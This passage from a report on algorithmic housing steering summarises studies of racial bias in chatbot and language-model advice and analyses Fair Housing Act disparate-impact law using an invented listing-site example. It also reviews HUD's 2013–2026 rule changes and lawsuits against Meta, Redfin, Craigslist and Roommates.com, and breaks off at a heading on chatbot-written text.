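A cue can change a model's answers even if the model rarely infers race from it. OLMo 2, another of the models, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. It may have responded to the wording without connecting it to race. For someone who gets different advice because of their dialect, the effect could be the same whether or not the model infers their race.

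The choice of cue also changed the apparent direction of bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue suggested that the model favored Black users and another that it favored white users. A study using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases. An audit that uses explicit racial labels therefore can't replace one that uses names or dialect. None of the prompts concerned housing, so these results don't show which way neighborhood recommendations would shift.

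*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) includes a housing question, about how much to offer someone for a house rather than where to live. The researchers asked GPT-4 for advice about 40 named people in 42 situations and repeated each prompt 100 times. Across the situations, names associated with Black women received the least favorable results. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as an estimate of the home's value, removed the differences in most cases, while adding descriptive details sometimes made them larger.

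The researchers varied names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race. They classify such differences as possible disparate impact because the test changes the name, not race itself.

ChatGPT can save details about a user and draw on them in later chats, so a cue about the user's race could carry over from one conversation to another. OpenAI's policy bars ChatGPT from saving sensitive facts such as race or religion unless the user asks it to, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). But a saved name or home address could still indicate race.

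*The Personalization Trap* (2025) offers indirect evidence that memory can affect answers. It tested 15 models' understanding of emotions with and without saved user profiles, and 11 performed significantly differently with the profiles. No comparable test has shown whether memory changes housing recommendations.

### Newer models and fixed lists

Two later experiments gave models a list to choose from, which made the answers easier to compare. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) adapted the GPT-4 housing test for 16 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to choose from 20 neighborhoods in each city, and the test measured how much better off the neighborhoods recommended to white users were than those recommended to Black users.

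Within a family of models, the larger versions tended to show a bigger gap, even though they also tended to score as less racist on a psychological questionnaire. A model's answers to direct questions about race are therefore a poor substitute for testing its recommendations.

Lo's *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) tested the newest models covered here: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Lo invented 150 renters in New York and gave each a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, the models chose five apartments from the same 120 real listings. Some requests gave no name, some gave a name that suggested a white or Black renter, and some mentioned a city housing voucher.

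Lo made 48 comparisons of the quality and cost of the recommendations, and only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that one, Claude Opus 5 recommended slightly cheaper apartments, relative to the cheapest suitable ones, to renters with vouchers, by an average of $27.60 a month. None of another 105 comparisons, which covered the neighborhoods' income, rents and racial make-up, was significant. Under one set of instructions, the median Black share in the areas GPT-5.6 Luna recommended was 4.7% for both groups of names. Repeating an identical request changed the answers more than changing the name did.

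This is good evidence that the renter's name had little effect on how the three models ranked these listings. It is weaker evidence about race in general, since a model may not associate a name with a race. The apartments also came from an expensive part of the market, which left less room for steering between rich and poor areas. The median household income in the recommended areas was about $158,000, compared with about $82,000 across New York's census tracts.

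Users who were treated equally could still get poor advice. Under the main set of instructions, 39% of GPT-5.6 Luna's recommendations were for an apartment even though another on the same list was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms.

Lo suggests that steering may occur when a model recommends where to look, and disappear when it chooses from a fixed list. Lo did not test this by asking the same models for open-ended advice. Jung's team also used a fixed list and still found differences by race, but they used older models, stated race explicitly and listed neighborhoods instead of apartments. Any of these could explain why the results differ.

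A direct test would give the same model the same renters and cues twice, once with a fixed list of neighborhoods and once with a free choice. It would also need to cover the products that home seekers use. Lo planned a small test of Perplexity, the Gemini app and ChatGPT with web search, using 20 of the invented renters, but did not run it.

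## The disparate-impact test applied to a recommender

Software can guide people of different races to different neighborhoods without breaking the law. If nobody intended the difference, a plaintiff usually has to bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. Courts decide these claims in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a policy causes the disparity. The defendant must then show that the policy serves a legitimate need. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

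Courts developed these steps in cases about employers, landlords and zoning boards. They are harder to apply to a recommender, which is software that chooses or ranks options for each user. HUD has stopped using the test in its own cases and has proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, which leaves such claims mainly to private plaintiffs and the states.

### The text of the regulation

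HUD's version of the test, 24 CFR 100.500, was still in force on July 9, 2026. Under it, a practice has a discriminatory effect if it disproportionately harms people who share a protected trait, or can be expected to. A practice also has such an effect if it "creates, increases, reinforces, or perpetuates segregated housing patterns" based on a protected trait.

The wording on segregation fits steering especially well. Suppose a chatbot sends Black and white users to different areas with equally good schools and similar rents. Neither group gets worse homes, but the advice could still keep the city segregated.

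The regulation divides the burden of proof as follows:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the practice "caused or predictably will cause a discriminatory effect".
2. The defendant must prove that the practice is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". The justification needs evidence and "may not be hypothetical or speculative".
3. The plaintiff may still win by proving that those interests "could be served by another practice that has a less discriminatory effect".

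A plaintiff does not have to wait until people have moved, because the disparate effect need only be predictable. A good justification is no defense to a claim of intentional discrimination.

### Inclusive Communities and robust causality

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Inclusive Communities Project, a nonprofit that helps low-income families find housing, had sued the state agency that awards tax credits to developers of low-income homes. In Dallas, 92% of the homes built with these credits were in census tracts where less than half of the residents were white. The nonprofit argued that the agency was prolonging segregation by approving too many homes in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs.

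The majority relied on the Act's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, which it read as referring to an action's results rather than its motive. It also noted that nine appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims before Congress amended the Act in 1988, and that Congress then added exemptions that would have been pointless if such claims did not exist. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that the employment precedent behind this reasoning was wrongly decided, since acting "because of" a trait requires intent.

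The majority also limited disparate-impact claims. A plaintiff who shows a statistical gap must also point to a policy that causes it. The Court said this "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". A developer's single decision about where to put a building may not count as a policy. Businesses must be allowed to consider market factors, and only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" are unlawful. If a defendant loses, the court should end the offending practice by race-neutral means where it can, since racial targets or quotas could be unconstitutional.

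Texas had also asked the justices which burdens of proof apply, but they declined to take up that question, as HUD (2023) noted in a later rule. This left room for lower courts to be stricter than the regulation. When the case returned to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the judge described the plaintiff's initial burden as "materially different (and more onerous)" than before and found that the nonprofit had not met it (*Inclusive Communities Project v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs*, 2016).

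The nonprofit lost again when it sued apartment owners and a management company near Dallas for refusing housing vouchers. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, read the 2015 opinion as stricter than HUD's regulation and upheld the dismissal for lack of robust causation, according to Justia's summary of *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019). Morris-Sammons (2025) argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* that the robust causation requirement has led courts to ignore the history of segregation when they assess a policy's effects. A claim against a recommender could therefore succeed or fail depending on where the plaintiff files it.

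### Measuring the disparity

All numbers in this example are invented. A listing site serves a city whose north side is mostly white and whose south side is mostly Black. Its default ranking learns from users' clicks. An expert examines one citywide search from each of 2,000 white and 2,000 Black users. The searches all have the same price limit, but users chose the other filters, such as commuting time. The expert counts how many users in each group saw at least one north-side home in their first ten results, then reruns the searches with two other rankings.

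| Ranking | White users who saw a north-side home | Black users who saw one | Ratio | Inquiries per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current learned ranking | 1,200 (60%) | 900 (45%) | 0.75 | 10.0 |
| Newest homes first | 1,160 (58%) | 1,080 (54%) | 0.93 | 8.0 |
| Learned ranking without zip-code browsing data | 1,180 (59%) | 1,060 (53%) | 0.90 | 9.8 |

The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher. For the current ranking, it is 45/60, or 0.75. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the 1978 federal employment guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. HUD's regulation has no such threshold, so a ratio above or below 0.8 would not decide a housing case.

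The significance test from the ad audits shows whether chance could explain the gap. The two groups' combined rate is 52.5%, so:

*Z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) = 9.5*

This is far above the usual threshold of 1.96. With only 80 users in each group, the same percentages would give a Z of 1.9, which is not significant. With a million users in each group, rates of 60.0% and 59.8% would give a Z of about 2.9, although the ratio would be 0.997 and few people would consider the difference important. On a large site, almost any gap can be statistically significant, so a court would also need to consider the size of the gap.

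The result also depends on how many search results the expert counts. If the expert counts the first 50, 95% of one group and 92% of the other might see a north-side home, for a ratio of 0.97. The plaintiff would probably propose counting the first ten results, and the site would probably propose the first 50. Data on how far users scroll would help a court choose between them.

### Separating the ranking from other causes

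The learned ranking accounts for 11 points of the 15-point gap. The other 4 points come from the filters users chose, and they remain even when the newest homes are listed first. If a plaintiff compared only the 60% and 45% figures, the defendant could object that Black and white users had searched for different things. Rerunning the same searches with the newest homes first largely answers that objection.

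The site could argue that its users caused the 11-point gap, since the ranking only learned from their clicks, but the site chose to use those clicks and decided how they would affect the ranking. The Supreme Court's example of an outside cause was federal law that left the Texas agency with little discretion, and no law requires a listing site to rank homes by clicks. An ad platform would have a stronger argument if the gap came from rival advertisers' bids, though the platform also designed the auction that responds to them.

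Outsiders usually cannot run this comparison because they don't have the site's search records or ranking software, and the site may not record users' race. The Court wanted judges to resolve weak cases promptly, so a plaintiff may need convincing facts before obtaining any of the company's data. The kind of audit described earlier, which uses invented accounts, could supply only some of those facts.

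### Choosing the policy to challenge

The plaintiff must also identify the policy. One user's list of ten homes is probably too narrow, much like the developer's single building decision. "The algorithm" may be too broad, because it includes filters, predictions, training data and business rules that have different effects. A better target would be a choice the site applies to every search, such as ranking by predicted clicks or using the zip codes a person has browsed.

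Frequent retraining makes this harder. If the site updates its model every week, the version that produced the evidence may no longer exist by trial. The plaintiff could instead challenge the retraining rule, which stays the same across updates and can turn a small difference in clicks into a large difference in exposure, as in the earlier two-area example.

A chatbot may have no written ranking rule to challenge. A plaintiff could treat the model and the company's standing instructions as the policy, then send the same housing request many times to show a consistent pattern. But it may be hard to show whether the pattern comes from the training data, the instructions or the web pages the chatbot retrieves.

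### The harm in a missing suggestion

A recommender can leave out a home without stopping anyone from renting or buying it. In the example, a Black user who wants to live on the north side can still search there directly or sort by date, so the site would argue that it has not made any dwelling unavailable. This defense is weaker for a chatbot that suggests five zip codes, because the user may not know the other options.

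The plaintiff would answer that human agents also steer by leaving out homes and neighborhoods. But HUD's steering rules concern conduct undertaken because of a protected trait, so they don't establish how much harm an unintended omission causes.

The size of the harm depends on whether a court counts the users who weren't shown a home or the households that would have moved into one. In the example, 180 fewer Black users saw a north-side home under the current ranking than with the newest homes listed first. If 2% of them would have moved there after seeing one, the ranking changed where about four households live. No published study provides that 2% figure for a real listing site. A plaintiff would find it much harder to prove that the ranking changed where people live than to prove that it showed them unequal information.

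The site might also deny that seeing more south-side homes is a disadvantage. The majority in *Inclusive Communities* found it hard to say in general that building low-income housing in the inner city instead of the suburbs, or in the suburbs instead of the inner city, was discriminatory. A plaintiff could respond with evidence about schools or pollution, or rely on the regulation's wording about segregation, which does not require one area to be better than the other.

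### Engagement as a legitimate need

Many recommenders learn from clicks, saves and inquiries, which companies call engagement. No court appears to have decided whether engagement is a legitimate interest under the Fair Housing Act.

The site in the example has a reasonable case. Its learned ranking produces 10 inquiries per 100 searches, compared with 8 when the newest homes come first. The site has measured this difference, so its justification is not speculative. Inquiries bring in revenue and suggest that users are finding homes they like. The Supreme Court wanted businesses to have room for such market considerations.

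The regulation requires the practice to be necessary to the interest the site claims. In employment cases, a test that excludes one group more than another must be a reasonable measure of how well people would do the job. By analogy, a court could require clicks to be a reasonable measure of how well the site helps people find homes, though the Supreme Court cautioned that the employment framework may not apply to housing in exactly the same way. Clicks are a weak measure because they depend on which homes the site shows and what users know about them. Inquiries are a better measure, and completed moves would be better still.

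How the site defines its interest could decide the case. If the interest is to get as many clicks as possible, any alternative that loses even one click doesn't fully serve it. But several rankings may be about equally good at helping users find suitable homes, if that is the interest. A court would probably accept engagement as a legitimate business aim, but the site would have more trouble showing that every input to its model is necessary to that aim.

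### A less discriminatory alternative

Sorting by date would narrow the gap from 15 points to 4, but it would also cut inquiries by a fifth, so the site could argue that the change does not serve its interest.

The third ranking in the table is a better alternative. It still learns from clicks but ignores which zip codes a user has browsed. It narrows the gap to 6 points, removing 9 of the 11 points the current ranking added. Inquiries fall from 10.0 to 9.8 per 100 searches, so the site keeps 90% of its gain over sorting by date. With these numbers, the plaintiff would have a strong case.

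The case would be harder if inquiries fell to 8.5, because the alternative would then keep only a quarter of the gain. The regulation does not specify how much of an interest an alternative must preserve. In an employment case, the Supreme Court said the alternative must be available and serve the defendant's "legitimate needs".

The plaintiff has to prove all this about software that the defendant built and can test far more easily. Without access to the model, an outside expert could suggest removing an input but could not measure how that would affect inquiries.

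### HUD's three rules

HUD first put the test into a regulation in 2013, describing it as the three-part test that the department and most federal courts already used (HUD, 2013). In September 2020, it replaced that rule with one meant to reflect *Inclusive Communities* (HUD, 2020). The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) objected that the new rule removed the defendant's burden to justify a policy and placed a heavy burden on the plaintiff instead. A plaintiff challenging a recommender could have had to attack the company's reasons before seeing its data.

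The 2020 rule never took effect. A federal court in Massachusetts put it on hold that October, and HUD restored the 2013 standard in March 2023, under President Biden.

Trump's second administration went further with Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". *HUD Sends Disparate Impact Rule Changes to OMB* (Blackwell and Springer, 2025) reports that HUD sent the White House a final rule on its disparate-impact standard for review that August. But on January 14, 2026, HUD published only a proposed rule, with 30 days for comment. The proposal would delete 24 CFR 100.500 and the sentence in 24 CFR 100.5(b) that allows proof by discriminatory effect.

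Besides citing the executive order, HUD said the regulation no longer reflected current law because case law had continued to develop. It also cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. HUD concluded that courts should interpret the Act themselves, and wrote that the repeal would not affect anyone's rights or obligations.

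Twenty-four attorneys general opposed the repeal in a joint comment letter, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Coalition Opposing Rollback of Crucial Fair Housing Regulations* (2026). In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), civil rights and housing groups also urged HUD to keep the rule.

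In a second proposal, on August 10, 2026, HUD proposed removing the parts of its Title VI regulation that cover unintended effects, and allowed 60 days for comment. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The change would matter to a public housing agency that used a recommender to advise voucher families, but much less to a commercial listing site or chatbot that receives no HUD funding.

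Other departments have finished similar repeals. The Justice Department amended its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced its repeal in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). As of early December 2026, HUD does not appear to have finalized either of its proposals.

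### The dispute over racial balancing

HUD's main constitutional argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes organizations to treat people differently by race. To avoid being sued, an organization has to study its outcomes by race, because it may not otherwise know that they differ, and it may then adjust its decisions to even them out. HUD made this argument in August about recipients of federal money, but it applies equally to a company worried about a Fair Housing Act claim.

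In the example, the simplest way for the listing site to bring its ratio to 1 would be to estimate each user's race and move north-side homes up the page for Black users. Two people with the same budget and browsing history would then see different homes because of race, which could itself be disparate treatment.

But the test does not require a ratio of 1. Removing the zip-code browsing data raises the ratio from 0.75 to 0.90 without using anyone's race to rank homes, though the site would still need race data or estimates to measure the result. HUD's objection is therefore stronger against numerical targets than against removing an input the site does not need. The Supreme Court expressed a similar concern about quotas in 2015 and responded by limiting disparate-impact claims instead of rejecting them.

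HUD's January notice also described its earlier rules as presuming unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differ. The text of 24 CFR 100.500 does not support this description, because the plaintiff must first prove that a practice caused the difference, and the defendant can then justify the practice.

On September 17, 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded to the wider federal campaign with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They describe disparate-impact liability as a longstanding and constitutional way to remove unjustified barriers, and argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance covers housing and lending as well as employment, education and health care, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key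 Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

HUD and the attorneys general disagree most directly about measurement. HUD treats studying outcomes by race as a burden that the law imposes on organizations and a first step toward racial balancing. The attorneys general recommend collecting data to make sure that policies are fair. Their approach is more practical for software, because a company that runs a recommender cannot find an unintended disparity without measuring it. There is still a risk that a company will respond to the numbers by adjusting results according to race.

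### What repeal would leave in place

Repeal would leave both the statute and *Inclusive Communities* in place, so federal courts would still have to accept disparate-impact claims unless Congress amended the Act or the Supreme Court overruled that decision. A reversal is possible because the 2015 decision was 5–4, and three of the five justices in the majority, Anthony Kennedy, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, have since left the Court.

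Private plaintiffs could still sue, and courts could keep using the three steps, as most did before 2013. Plaintiffs would lose the regulation's explicit wording on segregated housing patterns and its requirement that defendants support their justifications with evidence. They could ask judges to adopt the same standards, but judges could choose others.

State civil rights laws would also remain, and some recognize disparate impact independently of federal law. In 2025, HUD tried to impose conditions limiting how state agencies used federal enforcement money. Massachusetts and other states sued, alleging that the conditions would stop agencies from pursuing disparate-impact claims even where state law allows them. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia joined the lawsuit, according to Government Executive (2026). HUD gave up the conditions in September 2026 and the parties agreed to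 dismiss the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Secures Victory in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026).

HUD changed its enforcement well before any repeal. In a memo of September 16, 2025, it told staff to prioritize strong evidence of intentional discrimination and not to use disparate-impact theory, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents*. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, reported that the guidance HUD withdrew that month included its 2016 guide to proving disparate impact after *Inclusive Communities*. LeadingAge, an association of housing and care providers for older people, noted that the withdrawals also affected guidance on marketing and advertising homes. The states alleged in their complaint that HUD had cut nearly all its fair housing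 staff and brought almost no new discrimination charges in 2025.

A person steered by software could still complain to HUD, but without evidence of intent the complaint would have little chance under the current policy. Private fair housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 housing discrimination complaints of all kinds in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report*. The alliance warns that the decline does not mean less discrimination, since many groups had to cut services after the administration tried to withdraw their funding. For the first time since the series began in 1996, HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their data for the report.

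On August 26, 2026, a federal judge in Boston blocked HUD from restructuring a grant program in a way that would have taken money from more than 100 fair housing groups (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*). Such groups supplied the testers in *Havens*, and researchers at the National Fair Housing Alliance ran the audit of seven chatbot models. Because HUD no longer pursues disparate impact, much of the evidence for a case against a recommender would have to come from these groups.

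## Who is liable when software steers

No court appears to have found, after a trial, that an ad platform, listing site or chatbot unlawfully steered home seekers. The main lawsuits ended in settlements or have produced only early rulings, in which judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide whether the case can continue. Facebook, now Meta, is the defendant in most of them. The earliest suits challenged the targeting menus it gave advertisers, and later ones challenged how the company itself chose who saw an ad.

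### Targeting tools: the 2018 lawsuit and HUD's charge

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups sued Facebook in a New York federal court in March 2018 over menus that let housing advertisers exclude users by sex, family status and categories closely tied to race. Facebook had said in November 2016 that it would disable ethnic exclusions for housing ads. A year later it approved rental ads that excluded African American, Asian American and some Hispanic users, according to a 2022 U.S. Department of Justice complaint. HUD investigators who tried the tool were also able to exclude women, or users with an "African American" affinity, and Facebook never warned them that such an ad would be illegal.

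An advertiser that hides an apartment ad from Black users because of their race commits disparate treatment. The groups argued that Facebook also broke the law by creating these options and offering them to housing advertisers. The parties settled in March 2019, so no court ruled on that argument. Facebook agreed to stop letting housing, job and credit advertisers target people by age, gender or zip code, and to limit other options that could exclude protected groups, according to the Associated Press' *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019). Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who worked on the settled cases, told RISMedia that the most significant issue the settlements left unreformed was the algorithm that determines who gets an ad.

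HUD took up that issue a week later, alleging in its *Charge of Discrimination* of March 28, 2019, that Facebook considered sex, and close proxies for other protected traits, when it chose an ad's viewers and set the price of reaching each one.

HUD also tried to connect this process to intentional discrimination. The pages that users "like" vary sharply by protected trait, so software that groups people by their likes will largely group them by those traits too. HUD argued that such software would "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users."

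Facebook replied that it had been eager to find a solution, but that HUD had insisted on access to user data without adequate safeguards. In April 2019, Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge instead of a HUD judge. The Justice Department did not file the resulting lawsuit until 2022.

### Vargas v. Facebook: a user sues over the same tools

Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York City, looked for housing on Facebook between August 2018 and April 2019. Her searches for Manhattan produced no housing ads there. In early 2019, she and a white friend sat side by side and searched Facebook Marketplace with the same criteria. The friend saw more ads, in places Vargas preferred. Vargas and other users sued, alleging that advertisers had used Facebook's tools to hide housing ads from people like them.

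A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case in 2021. Goldman (2021) reported in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads* that the judge thought the plaintiffs should have alleged that suitable homes were available and advertised on Facebook when they searched. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one in *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). The majority thought it unreasonable to require Vargas to identify ads that she accused Facebook of hiding. It also held that Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, did not bar the claim.

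The side-by-side search resembles a paired test, but it is weak evidence of what caused the difference. Only paid ads used the targeting tools, and Vargas did not say whether the ads her friend saw were paid. Judge John Owens pointed out in dissent that Facebook labels paid ads "Sponsored", so she could have checked. The majority replied that she would lose later if she could not prove the ads were paid, but that this was no reason to end the case at the start. The decision left open whether any advertiser had excluded her. It is also unpublished, so it does not bind other courts.

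### United States v. Meta: the delivery algorithm

On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta over its ad-targeting menus, its tools for finding users who resembled an advertiser's customers, and the algorithms that choose who sees an ad. The department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact for each. It claimed that Meta had made homes unavailable, published discriminatory ads and limited information about suitably priced homes.

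The disparate-impact theory for ad delivery was that the algorithms sent some housing ads disproportionately away from Black users. To test this, the government had placed more than 150 ads for real, randomly selected houses in two neighboring towns in the New York area, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% white. The target audience contained equal numbers of Black and white users who lived nearby and were similar in income, sex and age. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times.

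According to the complaint, Meta disproportionately showed ads for homes in the mostly white town to white users and ads for homes in the mostly Black town to Black users. Further tests indicated that users' expressed interest in living in either town did not explain the pattern. This is close to the neighborhood test that the academic auditors never ran, and the most direct evidence of steering by an ad platform. But the complaint describes the gap only as "substantial and highly statistically significant," without percentages, and Meta never had to answer the evidence in court.

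The disparate-treatment theory was more ambitious because nobody alleged that a Meta employee had told the software to favor white users. The government argued that Meta discriminated intentionally by giving its algorithms data that revealed protected traits, failing to stop them from using it, and training them on the results of earlier discriminatory targeting. It also alleged that Facebook had recognized in 2018 that using these algorithms involved disparate treatment.

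This theory matters more now that HUD no longer pursues disparate-impact cases. If knowingly using proxies counts as intent, a steering claim could succeed without the three-step test. Meta could have answered that it wanted to predict clicks, and that knowing about a side effect is different from seeking it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose requires more than knowing that a policy will hurt one group.

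No judge resolved that dispute. The parties had already agreed to settle, and the court approved the agreement six days after the government filed the case, according to the Justice Department's case page. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing ads but denied any wrongdoing. The case also left open whether relevance and advertising revenue could justify a racial gap.

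### Equal Rights Center v. Meta: delivery under local law

The Equal Rights Center (2025), a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., sued Meta that February, alleging that the company's algorithm disproportionately showed ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. Imana and colleagues found the same pattern in their audit. The group relied on two local laws. The D.C. Human Rights Act forbids businesses from denying people equal enjoyment of their services because of race, and a consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive trade practices.

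The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* let all the claims against Meta proceed on July 24, 2025. Meta had argued that the local ban on discriminatory advertisements should govern the case. Judge Yvonne Williams disagreed because the college ads did not themselves suggest that anyone would be refused. She accepted that personalized ad delivery could be a service Meta provides to its users, and called the allegation of unequal service "archetypal."

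On disparate impact, Williams required the group to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity, and she held that its allegations about the delivery algorithm did so. This suggests that a plaintiff can get past the first stage without explaining how an algorithm works internally. Williams did not decide whether the disparity exists or whether Meta can justify it. She also allowed a claim that Meta had misled users by telling them it matched ads to people by relevance without disclosing the role of race.

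The July 2025 order appears to be the latest published ruling in the case. It does not bind courts outside the District, but its reasoning could also apply to housing ads because it does not depend on what an ad is selling. Brody (2025) argues in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* that state consumer protection laws can partly make up for the federal retreat from civil rights enforcement.

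### Redfin: a price rule written by people

The National Fair Housing Alliance and several local groups sued Redfin in October 2020 over its minimum home prices. Redfin, which is a brokerage as well as a listing site, did not offer its full services for homes priced below a minimum that varied by market. The groups alleged that homes in mostly nonwhite areas fell below the minimum far more often than homes in mostly white areas, so buyers and sellers in the mostly nonwhite areas were less likely to get a Redfin agent or a discount on commission.

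The rule did not mention race, so disparate impact was central to the claim. Redfin had an obvious business reason for the rule, because commissions on cheap homes may not cover an agent's costs. The groups could answer that a lower minimum, or a higher fee on cheap homes, would also cover those costs. The parties settled in April 2022, so no court decided whether the cost of serving cheap homes justified the rule. Redfin denied wrongdoing, paid $4 million and agreed to change the rule and expand its services for lower-priced homes.

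A written minimum price is much easier to challenge than a ranking learned from data. A plaintiff can use public prices to compare the share of homes below the minimum in different neighborhoods, without seeing the company's software or knowing any user's race. Redfin also set the minimum itself, so it could not blame advertisers or the people who wrote the listings.

### Section 230: Craigslist and Roommates.com

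Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Many courts apply a three-part test, under which the law protects a defendant if it provides an interactive online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information.

In *Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law v. Craigslist* (2008), the plaintiffs objected to rental ads that users had posted with phrases such as "no minorities". A newspaper that printed those ads could be liable under subsection (c) of the Fair Housing Act. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled that Craigslist could not be held liable, because its users wrote the ads and nothing on the site prompted them to state a racial preference. The plaintiffs could still pursue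 the landlords.

A few weeks later, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a roommate-matching site in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com*. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus the kinds of people they would live with. It used the answers to decide which profiles to show. The court held that a site loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com kept its protection for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

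A company that loses that protection can still win the case. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Roommates.com, holding that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to choosing a roommate.

The *Vargas* majority compared Facebook to Roommates.com because Facebook had created the categories, assigned users to them and given housing advertisers simple menus for excluding people. Facebook called these "neutral tools" that advertisers had chosen to misuse, according to MediaPost's *Courts Side Against Meta In Battles Over Discriminatory Ads*. The majority answered that Facebook had promoted the tools to housing advertisers, so offering them to other industries did not make them neutral.

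The legal scholar Eric Goldman objects in *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling* that, under this reasoning, Facebook could lose its protection by offering targeting options, even if no advertiser had used them against Vargas. The law firm Pillsbury also warned that the decision made the law less certain and could discourage useful algorithms.

### Does Section 230 cover a platform's own ranking?

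A platform can argue that it is acting as a publisher when it chooses and orders other people's posts. A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and a website with millions of posts needs software to do the same job. Two federal appeals courts, the Second Circuit in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and the Fourth Circuit in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), have largely accepted this argument in cases about extremist content on Facebook.

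The opposing argument is that a ranking is the platform's own act. The Third Circuit adopted a version of it in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a 10-year-old girl died attempting a challenge she had seen in a recommended video. The court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. In the *Equal Rights Center* case, Williams reasoned that the alleged harm came from Meta's decision to send college ads to people by race, not from anything the colleges had written. Meta could not avoid the claim just because it would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' ads.

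That reasoning fits housing better than it fits extremist posts. In *Craigslist*, the words of the ad were unlawful, and the plaintiffs wanted to hold the site liable for them. An ordinary apartment ad is lawful, and its wording stays the same when a platform shows it to fewer Black users. If the landlord did not ask for this, either the platform is responsible or nobody is. But a court that treats all selection as publishing could still protect the platform, whatever its reasons for selecting.

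Two 2026 rulings help plaintiffs, although both concern claims that social media harms young people. On April 10, the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims about Instagram's design, because the alleged harm came from how the platform works and not from what people post, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

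In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit on August 10 dismissed Meta's early appeals from rulings that had denied it Section 230 protection. The court called Section 230 a defense to liability and "not immunity from suit," as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A platform that loses on this point in a western state must now usually wait until the trial court has finished to appeal. That could let a housing plaintiff obtain records that outside auditors cannot see. The Ninth Circuit did not decide what Section 230 covers, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes.

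### Text that a chatbot writes

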